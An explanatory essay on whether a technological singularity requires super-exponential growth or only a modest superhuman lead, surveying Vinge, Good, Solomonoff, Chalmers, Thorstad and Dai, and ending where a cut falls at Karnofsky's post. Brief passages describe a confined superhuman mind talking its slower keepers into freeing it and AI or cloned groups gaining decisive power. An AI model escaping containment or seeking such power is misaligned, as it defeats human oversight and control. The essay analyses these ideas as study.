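# Does a singularity need super-exponential growth, or would a modest lead over humans be enough?

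## What "singularity" has meant

The technological singularity is a hypothetical change in history after which the methods people now use to forecast human affairs would fail. Writers who use the term agree on little else. Some think forecasting would fail because technology would improve faster and faster until no one could foresee what came next. Others think it would fail because better minds, whether machines or enhanced people, would invent things ordinary humans could not anticipate, even if progress did not speed up. Many writers hold both views without saying which one their argument depends on. The distinction matters because either development could happen without the other. Progress might accelerate without any superhuman mind, and minds somewhat better than ours might appear while growth stayed steady.

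The word "singularity" entered the subject through a conversation with John von Neumann, which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in a 1958 tribute to his late colleague. They had discussed how technology and the human way of life kept changing faster, as though history were approaching "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a survey from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents this alongside a 1965 passage by the statistician I. J. Good, who argued that machines able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion". Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it, describes only acceleration and does not mention the superior minds on which Good's account depends.

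Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term in a 1983 opinion article and a widely read essay ten years later. Vinge (1993), in *What is the Singularity?*, ties the break to the creation of minds greater than human, but also describes a runaway. In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained his choice of the word by stressing that nothing need become infinite there. For example, the graph of 1/x is unbounded near zero, while the graph of the absolute value of x stays finite there but has a corner, where the slope jumps from −1 to 1. Both graphs have a singular point at zero, and Vinge's metaphor requires only the second kind. In the same talk, he suggested that the closest historical parallel was perhaps the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom. He listed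 Ulam's theme, progress too rapid and complex to follow, as a separate comparison.

### Three schools and nine meanings

The use of "singularity" had become muddled by 2007, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted it into three schools of thought in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, argues that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but that the recent past is a poor guide because advances in technology speed up further advances. In its strong form, the school holds that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive, including artificial intelligence.

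Yudkowsky called Vinge's school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that technology that improves on them will make the future fundamentally different. Its strong claim is that people can't predict anything about a world run by minds smarter than their own, just as they can't predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, unless they play chess at its level.

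The intelligence explosion school includes Good and Yudkowsky himself. Its members observe that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Machine intelligence would then rise far above human level before physical limits stopped it.

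Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims mostly conflict. His example was a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim that humans cannot outguess a greater mind. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because designers who think at the speed of transistors would not keep to a timetable set by human engineers. A person therefore cannot consistently accept all three strong claims.

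Sandberg's longer list has nine meanings, several of which matter little here. One places the singularity at the inflexion point, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which Yudkowsky dismissed as a definition with no argument attached. Others bear directly on how speed relates to intelligence. "Accelerating change" covers both exponential and super-exponential growth. "Emergence of superintelligence" requires no particular rate. "Phase transition" means a shift to a new form of organisation, such as another kind of intelligence succeeding humanity. "Infinite progress", in which the rate of advance becomes infinite at a finite date, has few if any believers, but Sandberg complains that critics often take it for the only meaning and reject the whole subject as unphysical. Under the "prediction horizon" meaning, which he attributes to Vinge, either rapid change or superhuman intelligence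 makes the future impossible to predict, and almost all of the dispute is about which of the two a singularity requires.

Sandberg also describes a case without acceleration, which he calls linear takeover. Suppose that human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows along a straight line, Y = a + bt. At some date the line crosses X. Sandberg adds, following a sketch of Yudkowsky's, that people notice differences in intelligence poorly when both minds are far below human level and keenly when they are near it, so steady progress would look like a sudden leap. The model is deliberately crude and treats intelligence as a single quantity. It shows that machines could overtake people without machine progress speeding up. It does not settle whether forecasting would fail after that point.

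Philosophers have tended to narrow the word. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He adopts a moderate sense, Good's intelligence explosion, with or without infinities. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, describes a fundamental discontinuity in human history, after which people's fate depends largely on how they deal with artificial agents. Popular usage has become looser. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way and called it part of one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. That description fits Sandberg's "accelerating change", but without a tipping point it doesn't fit the senses that involve a wall or an intelligence explosion.

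### Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability

The clearest way to separate these meanings comes from a 1998 exchange, which the economist Robin Hanson collected in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea; 13 did, and Vinge answered them. One commenter was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Sandberg credits with first noting the main groupings. Bostrom distinguished three meanings of the word. Verticality is a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the creation of artificial minds superior to human ones. Unpredictability is a point beyond which people can foresee nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from the laws of physics.

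Bostrom observed that Vinge seemed to believe in all three but didn't make clear which were part of the definition. If technology took off and superhuman machines arrived, but people could still predict events fairly well, we could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom rightly called this a purely verbal question. But naming the components separately lets us ask a substantive one, which is whether Superintelligence could bring about Unpredictability without Verticality.

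In his replies, Vinge called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He reduced his own position to two statements: that superhuman intelligence looks achievable if technical progress continues, and that its existence would produce forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than those of the past. Neither statement includes a rate of growth. Vinge expected the transition to be extremely fast, and hoped it would be slow, but an expectation about pace need not be part of a definition. In his 2005 talk he allowed for both a soft takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman intelligence takes years, and a hard takeoff, which might be over in less than 100 hours. He counted both as ways the singularity could happen. He also agreed with Bostrom that a revolution in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, would not be a singularity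 if no superintelligence came with it. So Vinge didn't think very fast technological progress was sufficient for a singularity, and he probably didn't think it was necessary.

Some argue that only super-exponential growth would produce a singularity, because people can adjust their forecasts to any steady growth rate, even a high one, but not to a rate that keeps rising. Others argue that minds moderately better than human ones would be enough, whatever the growth rate, because people cannot foresee ideas they are unable to have. Still others, including Bostrom, doubt that either change would make prediction impossible.

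Readers can easily overlook how strong a failure of prediction the argument needs. Bostrom's Unpredictability is an almost total failure. Vinge's "less understandable" is much milder, and so is the idea that the forecasting horizon, meaning how far ahead a given method of prediction is still better than guessing, might shrink from decades to months. An argument can show that the horizon would shrink without showing that prediction would fail completely.

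### Linear, exponential and super-exponential growth

The word "accelerating" is too vague to settle the question because it can describe quite different curves. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays constant. In super-exponential growth the percentage keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The three curves below all start at 1 and reach 2 after fifty years (t is years elapsed).

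| Year | Linear, 1 + t/50 | Exponential, 2^(t/50) | Super-exponential, 100/(100 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 100 |

For the first 50 years, the super-exponential curve is the lowest of the three. It starts out growing at 1% a year, while the exponential grows at a constant rate of about 1.4%. Its growth rate reaches 2% by year 50, 10% by year 90 and 100% in year 99. The first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. Because these intervals never add up to more than 100 years, an unlimited number of doublings fits in before year 100, and the curve passes every finite value by then. This is a finite-time singularity. It is a property of the equation and does not by itself show that history follows the same curve.

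Sandberg discusses an equation for the growth of knowledge, X′ = gX^φ, that covers all three cases. X is the amount of knowledge, X′ is the rate at which it increases, g is a positive constant, and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 0, existing knowledge doesn't help and growth is linear. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date; the last column of the table shows the case in which φ is 2 and g is 0.01. A small change in φ, from just below 1 to just above it, therefore completely changes the long-run behaviour.

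Not all super-exponential growth reaches infinity in finite time. Kurzweil has proposed that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, which gives a curve that steepens forever but has a finite value on every date. Some economists have rejected equations that do reach infinity, arguing that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg replies that such a model may describe the present and near future accurately but stop applying before the date when it reaches infinity, in which case the infinity is a sign that some other process must take over. That seems right, though the equation can indicate that growth will change in character without indicating what it will change into.

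### What a modest lead could consist of

Bostrom's second component also needs to be divided into levels. In *FAQ*, an online posting, Bostrom (1998) reserves "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Chalmers includes a lower level, AI+, which is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His AI++ is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He calls the claim that AI+ will lead to AI++ the key premise of the intelligence explosion. Anyone who thinks a modest lead is enough for a singularity doesn't need that premise, because a modest lead is a limited advantage over the best humans that does not keep compounding.

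A lead over humans can be in speed, number or quality of thought. A mind with a lead in speed might do a year of human thinking in a month. Vinge calls a human-like mind that is only faster weak superhumanity, and a mind that thinks in better ways strong superhumanity. Chalmers doesn't count a machine as more intelligent just because it runs faster, so there could be an explosion of speed without one of intelligence, or the reverse. He also mentions a "population explosion", a rapid growth in the number of artificial researchers. A lead in number might mean a hundred thousand copies of one good engineer, who could try many designs at once but could do little to speed up work in which each step depends on the one before. A lead in quality would produce ideas that no human would reach, however long they worked.

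None of these has to involve super-exponential growth. If machine researchers doubled the pace of all research once and never improved again, a quantity that used to double every fifty years would double every twenty-five from then on.

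## The view that a singularity needs super-exponential growth

On one view, that single doubling in the pace of research would not be a singularity, because forecasts would keep failing only if the growth rate kept rising. The main argument for expecting such growth concerns machines that design better machines.

### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, often dated 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Chalmers treats this passage as the basic argument for a singularity.

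Good's argument is incomplete, and Chalmers fills in one missing step. If people designed the first such machine, and it can design something better than the best that people can design, then it can design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor and to every machine after that, so each machine is more intelligent than the last.

But a system can keep improving forever and still stay below a fixed limit. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh imagines a system whose every improvement is half the size of the one before. If the first adds 50% of the system's starting intelligence, the second 25%, the third 12.5% and so on, the total never exceeds double the starting level. So Good's argument also needs assumptions about how large each improvement is and how long it takes.

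### Doublings that take less and less time

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out what would happen if the doubling time kept shrinking. In the simplest version, human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Machine researchers, running on the computers they are improving, then take over. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. The total time, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., never exceeds four years. After ten doublings, computers are about a thousand times faster, and the unlimited number of doublings still to come would have to fit into the remaining day and a half.

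This tidy series is a later simplification. Yudkowsky published a version of it in 1996, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, presents it as Solomonoff's toy model. Solomonoff's own equations also included money:

- c′ = Rx
- (ln x)′ = Ac

The variable c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. R is yearly spending on machine researchers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. In the first equation, the community grows by as many machine researchers as the budget can buy. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant A so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. A larger community lowers the cost faster,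 and each dollar then adds more researchers.

Solomonoff found that c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive level of spending. If one year's budget could buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, c reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback between researchers and costs.

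He took the infinity only as a sign that the equations would stop being valid near that date. He forecast instead that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

These models are close relatives of the equation for the growth of knowledge in Sandberg's survey. Written for AI capability, A, it is

dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a positive constant and r measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further improvement. To see what r does, work out how long one doubling takes. Moving from A to 2A takes a time proportional to A^(1−r). The next doubling starts from 2A instead of A, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The same ratio applies to every later doubling.

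| r | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | All doublings together take, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | no limit |
| 1 | the same time | no limit |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 14.9 times as long |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.4 times as long |
| 2 | half as long | twice as long |

When r is below 1, capability still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 0.7, the eleventh doubling takes eight times as long as the first. When r is exactly 1, the doubling time is constant, which is exponential growth. When r is even slightly above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite. The four-year series above has the same timing as r = 2, and Solomonoff's equations approach r = 2 once machine researchers greatly outnumber human ones.

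Within this family of equations, all super-exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's super-exponential curve stays finite, so it lies outside the family. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an equation for this kind of growth, dA/dt = A log A. The paper also argues that reaching infinity would require the time for one round of improvement to shrink towards zero, which seems very unlikely in practice. The view is therefore easier to defend if it claims that a singularity needs a rising growth rate rather than an infinity.

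### How far machines would have to rise

For Chalmers, a singularity requires a large rise in intelligence as well as a rapid one. His argument has three premises: there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human; it will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human; and AI+ will lead to the far more intelligent AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He adds the condition that no disaster, lack of interest, deliberate ban or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

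The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which holds that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to build intelligent machines. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Ten such rounds multiply intelligence by 2.6, and fifty multiply it by 117. In a commentary on Chalmers's article, Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases may approach a limit, as in Walsh's example. Chalmers answered that his formal definitions already require each step to exceed some fixed minimum size. That answers the logical objection, but real machines might not meet the requirement.

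The thesis does not by itself imply super-exponential growth. If every round takes a year, a 10% gain per round is ordinary exponential growth at 10% a year. Chalmers gets super-exponential growth by adding Solomonoff's assumption that the machines double in speed each round. An unlimited number of rounds then fits into four years, and he writes that this process "would truly deserve the name 'singularity'". He accepts that physical limits would stop the growth before it became infinite, but thinks human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

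In a later reply to his commentators, Chalmers said that intelligence merely greater than human was an important topic but "falls short of a full singularity". Hanson had complained that the argument's conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually raise human intelligence to the level of AI++. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored how long this would take. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years, and Chalmers counted that as AI+ at best.

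Chalmers agrees that a modest lead is not enough, but he doesn't insist on super-exponential growth. He would accept steady 10% improvements if the rounds were short enough. His verdict on AI+ follows from his definition of a singularity as a rise to superintelligence, so it gives no independent reason to think that people could still forecast a world with AI+ in it.

### Whether growth could keep accelerating

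Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and there is a sharp break in human history. He notes that exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, since its percentage rate is constant. He accepts prolonged exponential growth as a version of the hypothesis, but thinks it is often too slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. By contrast, the machine in a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* takes 7.5 months to double its intelligence and 17.9 months to multiply it by a thousand, and its intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

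Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt growth of this kind. The first is that such growth would be extraordinary, so its defenders need extraordinary evidence. A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that economic growth has looked hyperbolic over the long run of history, and that it would not be extraordinary for the pattern to continue. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier made a similar point about population. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that virtually nothing grows super-exponentially. Christiano replied in a comment that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then to 0.1% and 1%.

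Population is also Thorstad's best example of how such growth ends. A well-known model from 1960 implied that the number of people would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Christiano himself said that economic output had grown only at a roughly exponential rate since 1950. History therefore shows that super-exponential growth can last a long time, but can also stop well before the date at which the equation reaches infinity.

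Thorstad's second objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by using far more money and labour. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

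The commenter replied that growth can accelerate even though each improvement is harder than the last, provided that the supply of research labour grows faster than the difficulty. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* derives a condition for this from a standard economic model of research:

r = 1 + λ − β

In this version, A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work.

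Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3. After each doubling of A, the next doubling would take a workforce of fixed size 1.23 times as long. But the workforce has also doubled and now works 1.74 times as fast, so the doubling takes only 0.71 times as long as the last, and r is 1.5. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, then r is 0.7 and growth slows. Thorstad's figures for drugs and chips show that β is above zero, but growth fails to accelerate only if β is at least as large as λ. The reply, in turn, shows only that an explosion of research labour is consistent with ideas getting harder to find, not that λ is larger than β in AI research.

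Two more objections concern limits. Thorstad expects bottlenecks in algorithms, mining, factory construction and energy supply. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. He also expects physical constraints, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These objections show that acceleration would end, which Solomonoff and Chalmers accept. The dispute is about how far machines could get first. A tenfold limit on speed would rule out an explosion, but machines could still think ten times as fast as people, which is a large advantage by ordinary standards.

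Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Felten had used chess to make the same point in a second post for Princeton CITP. Chess programs' ratings on the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess skill, rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while computers improved exponentially.

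But Elo is a logarithmic scale. A player who is 100 points ahead can expect to win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each additional 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again. A steady gain in Elo is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that progress in chess could equally well count as linear or exponential. This weakens Thorstad's objection, but it also creates a problem for his opponents. Intelligence has no agreed unit, unlike processing speed or the number of researchers, and a change of scale can turn an exponential into a straight line. So nobody can say whether intelligence is growing super-exponentially without first specifying how to measure it.

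The evidence for the proportionality thesis is also thin. Chalmers suggested that Alan Turing's design abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet Turing's led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. It also concerns design skill rather than intelligence, and some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Felten suggested that the returns to intelligence might be much weaker than Chalmers supposed. If the rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence after T years is roughly proportional to T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

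### Exponential growth has no special moment

Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of a singularity, argues mainly from exponential trends, such as the regular doublings of Moore's law. He argues that each advance provides better tools for making the next, a principle he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to Walsh, Kurzweil used current trends to predict a singularity around 2045.

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals never reaches a point where its growth changes character. Walsh contrasts the function 1/(1 − t), which has a mathematical singularity at t = 1, with 2^t, which has a finite slope everywhere and is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Kevin Kenny, a reader of Felten's first post, observed that an exponential looks the same from every point on it. If a quantity doubles every ten years, the next ten years bring one doubling whether they begin in 1950 or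 2050. The later rise is larger in absolute terms only because it starts from a larger quantity.

Felten compared exponential growth with a savings account that pays 1% interest, whose owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". A much higher growth rate need not cause an explosion either. Computing power grew by about 60% a year for roughly fifty years, a ten-billion-fold increase, but in his judgement this had not fundamentally changed human existence. He explained that people value computing power only for what it helps them get, such as better health, and that turning it into those things brings sharply diminishing returns.

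If growth is exponential, forecasters have to date a singularity by a level they consider important, such as the point at which machines match the human brain, because the date can't be read from the shape of the curve. Walsh doubts that this point is special. He argues that human intelligence is one position on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and that nothing guarantees that runaway growth begins just above it. He still expected machines to reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but thought that without runaway growth their effect on the economy and society might be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists had predicted. His definition of a singularity requires only that intelligence grow exponentially. He therefore agrees with Chalmers that superhuman machines are not enough, though exponential growth is a weaker requirement than the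 hyperbolic growth in Thorstad's models.

### Why a single step might not be enough

The strongest reason for requiring super-exponential growth is that forecasters can adjust to a faster exponential rate. Suppose that some measure of technology doubles every ten years until machine researchers arrive, and every five years after that. A forecaster who relies on the old rate expects it to double in the next decade, but it quadruples. This is a serious error, but after a few years she can measure the new doubling time, and her forecasts become as good as they were before.

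Now suppose the rate keeps rising, with r = 2. The first doubling takes ten years, the second five and the third two and a half. After each doubling, the forecaster assumes the next will take as long as the last. In year 10 she expects one doubling over the next ten years, but all the remaining doublings happen in that time, because 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 10. In year 15 she expects one doubling over the next five years, and again all the remaining doublings happen in that time. The same is true after every later update.

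In reply to a question under *Summary*, Thorstad wrote that if growth accelerates only briefly, the result is something like the rise in world population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole.

The forecasting argument applies only to people who extrapolate a constant growth rate. Someone who recognised the super-exponential curve could fit the right equation to it and predict the next few doublings accurately, until the equation broke down.

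It is also doubtful that a constant rate of progress guarantees successful forecasts. Solomonoff asked what a scientific community a hundred times the size of the existing one would do to society. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, space travel, nuclear weapons and large computers, and he imagined all of these arriving in a single year. That shock comes from the size of the community. If the community grew to a hundred times its old size and then stopped growing, forecasters could measure the new pace of research precisely and still not know what discovery as important as quantum mechanics would come the next year.

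The commenter who had questioned Thorstad objected more directly that the break in history comes when humans are no longer the most intelligent agents in the world and no longer control their own fate. The commenter asked where on the curve Thorstad would place the event horizon if machine intelligence passed the human level and then grew exponentially for another 200 years. The curve has no special point of its own, so the only obvious candidate is the moment it crosses the human level.

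## The view that a modest lead over humans is enough

If the break in history comes when machines surpass humans, how fast they improve afterwards may not matter. People who take this view often quote Vinge, as do people who think a singularity needs runaway growth, and his writing supports both views.

### What Vinge claimed in 1993 and in 1998

In his 1993 essay, also circulated as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He thought such intelligence might come from computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biology. He described the singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded", and wrote that he saw superhumanity as its essence. He thought that without superhuman minds,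 progress would produce a glut of technology that people never properly absorbed.

But Vinge also expected superhuman minds to make progress much faster, partly by creating still more intelligent minds in less and less time. He called this change "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", using "exponential" loosely, since such growth would be super-exponential. Later in the essay he imagined a future without a singularity, in which engineers found that they could not automate the design of better hardware, computers stopped improving, and there was never "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". He had now called two different things the essence, but he probably saw no need to choose between them because he expected superhuman minds to cause the runaway.

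Vinge did separate them during Hanson's 1998 discussion. In *Singularity*, a message that Hanson forwarded to a mailing list that September, Vinge (1998) repeated the two statements to which he had reduced his position, that superhuman intelligence is plausible and that it would make progress qualitatively less understandable. He added that these statements left the form of the post-human world entirely open. For planning, he divided the possibilities into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, and no singularity at all (or none that anyone could recognise). He had also come to find a very gentle route more plausible: Metaman, the idea that humanity and its machines are gradually merging into one global organism. He recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 AI conference had thought this version happened centuries ago.

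However, he ranked a very hard takeoff, arising from systems made of many small distributed parts, as the most probable outcome. His second most probable outcome was that there would be no singularity because programmers would never learn to manage complex software. Metaman tied for third with intelligence amplification, the use of technology to extend human minds. So although his definition doesn't include an explosion, he is a poor authority for the claim that a singularity would probably arrive without one.

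### Whether faster thought is enough

The smallest lead that Vinge discussed was weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that only runs faster. In 1993 he used it to argue that people could not safely lock a superhuman mind away. He asked readers to imagine being confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, he wrote, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. This lead is enormous, since one of the prisoner's years takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time, but it does not grow.

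Five years later Vinge applied the idea to uploads, which are computer copies of particular human brains. He liked this example because it avoids most people's reasons for thinking superhuman machines are impossible. If engineers only raised the clock rate, the uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", but to everyone outside they would be a form of superhumanity.

Yet Vinge doubted that speed alone would give a mind better ideas. In his 1993 essay, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from considering strong superhumanity, though he admitted it was hard to say precisely what that would be like.

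This makes weak superhumanity an awkward example of his second statement. A fast upload would reach ideas that people could also reach, given time. People would struggle to keep up with its progress, but it isn't obvious that the ideas themselves would be harder to understand. A lead in quality fits the statement better. Vinge's main evidence for what such a lead could do was the comparison between humans and other animals.

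Other writers who don't rely on an explosion have mostly argued that a limited lead would be enough to take power, or that it would greatly speed up progress. These are different from the claim that people would no longer be able to understand or predict events.

### Ten thousand von Neumanns

One of these arguments for power uses human clones instead of machines. In *Modest Superintelligences*, a 2012 post on the web forum LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai supposed for the sake of argument that an intelligence explosion is impossible, and asked what people could still build. Dai proposed three grades of "modest superintelligence", or MSI, all based on John von Neumann. The last column is the number of minds multiplied by their speed.

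| Grade | Minds | Speed | Human-speed years of thought per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI-1 | 10^5 biological clones | normal | 10^5 |
| MSI-2 | 10^10 brain emulations | 10 times human | 10^11 |
| MSI-3 | 10^20 brain emulations | 1,000 times human | 10^23 |

Dai called these superintelligences modest because building them would not depend on machines rapidly improving themselves, or on other questionable assumptions about the nature of intelligence. The clones in MSI-1 would be raised to work together towards a goal such as building MSI-2, which would consist of brain emulations, the sort of uploads Vinge discussed. Only MSI-1 is modest in size, since MSI-2 would do more thinking in a year than everyone now alive.

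He put the cost of MSI-1 at about $100 billion, or $10 million per clone, and compared it with the Apollo programme. But at that price $100 billion pays for 10,000 clones, the number commenters on the post went on to use, and his 100,000 would cost $1 trillion. He also put the cost at about 0.25% of the world's annual output, which implies a world economy of only $40 trillion. A graph in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, shows world output passing $100 trillion by 2015, in dollars adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries. On that measure, $100 billion is about 0.1% of a year's output and $1 trillion is about 1%. Children take two decades to raise, so the yearly cost would be a small fraction of either figure, which a large country could afford.

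Dai argued that, in return, a nation would have a reasonable chance of gaining an insurmountable lead in whichever technologies drive the singularity, and with it considerable control over the outcome.

Commenters doubted that the clones would be as intelligent as von Neumann. Suppose he was one in a billion, which is six standard deviations above average, and that genes account for half of the variation in intelligence. The best guess is then that his genes contributed three of those standard deviations, and his upbringing and luck the other three. A typical clone would inherit only the genetic part and would be one in 750, which is very bright, but about ten million people alive today are already that intelligent.

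One commenter replied that the clones would still differ, so about a hundred in 100,000 would surpass von Neumann. This seems too high, because it lets the clones vary as much as unrelated people do. With identical genes and otherwise the same assumptions, about one in 100,000 would surpass him, or about 27 if we allow for uncertainty over how much of his own ability was genetic. Dai pointed out that he had budgeted for the best upbringing money could buy. Someone else argued that the clones should regress towards the average of von Neumann's family, which was probably high. Another commenter countered that the usual estimates of heritability include some effects of family culture, so genes may account for less than half.

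Others asked why 10,000 geniuses would work as one, since the world's many educated people don't act as a superintelligence. The reply was that clones with the same education would have similar values and so coordinate better, and that the ten-thousandth most intelligent person is probably much less productive than the first. The best precedent offered was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which more than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to build. The commenter who mentioned it would call such a group weakly superintelligent, and another said the same of Apple. Someone else objected that this stretched the word to cover any powerful entity. The objection is reasonable. If large organisations already count as modest superintelligences, people have lived alongside them for a long time without losing the ability to forecast, and it is hard to see why one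 more would cause a singularity.

Another obstacle was that nobody could yet clone a human being. One commenter warned that the method that produced Dolly the sheep would cause huge numbers of miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children for every success. Choosing the best of about six embryos looked more practical, but it might add only 8 to 12 IQ points even if doctors could rank the embryos perfectly. Another commenter doubted that the project would be faster than ordinary progress. That doubt was reasonable, since clones born in 2013 would be only thirteen in 2026.

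Dai explained why his cloning proposal called for so large a team. If an explosion were possible, he wrote, a group could turn a narrow win in the race to brain emulation into a big one. Without an explosion, the group would have to win by a large margin, because nothing would enlarge its lead afterwards. This counts against the idea that a modest lead is enough, at least for gaining power.

### Several hundred million copies

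Machines might gain that bigger lead through numbers alone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumed an AI system that can do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer. He set aside superintelligence.

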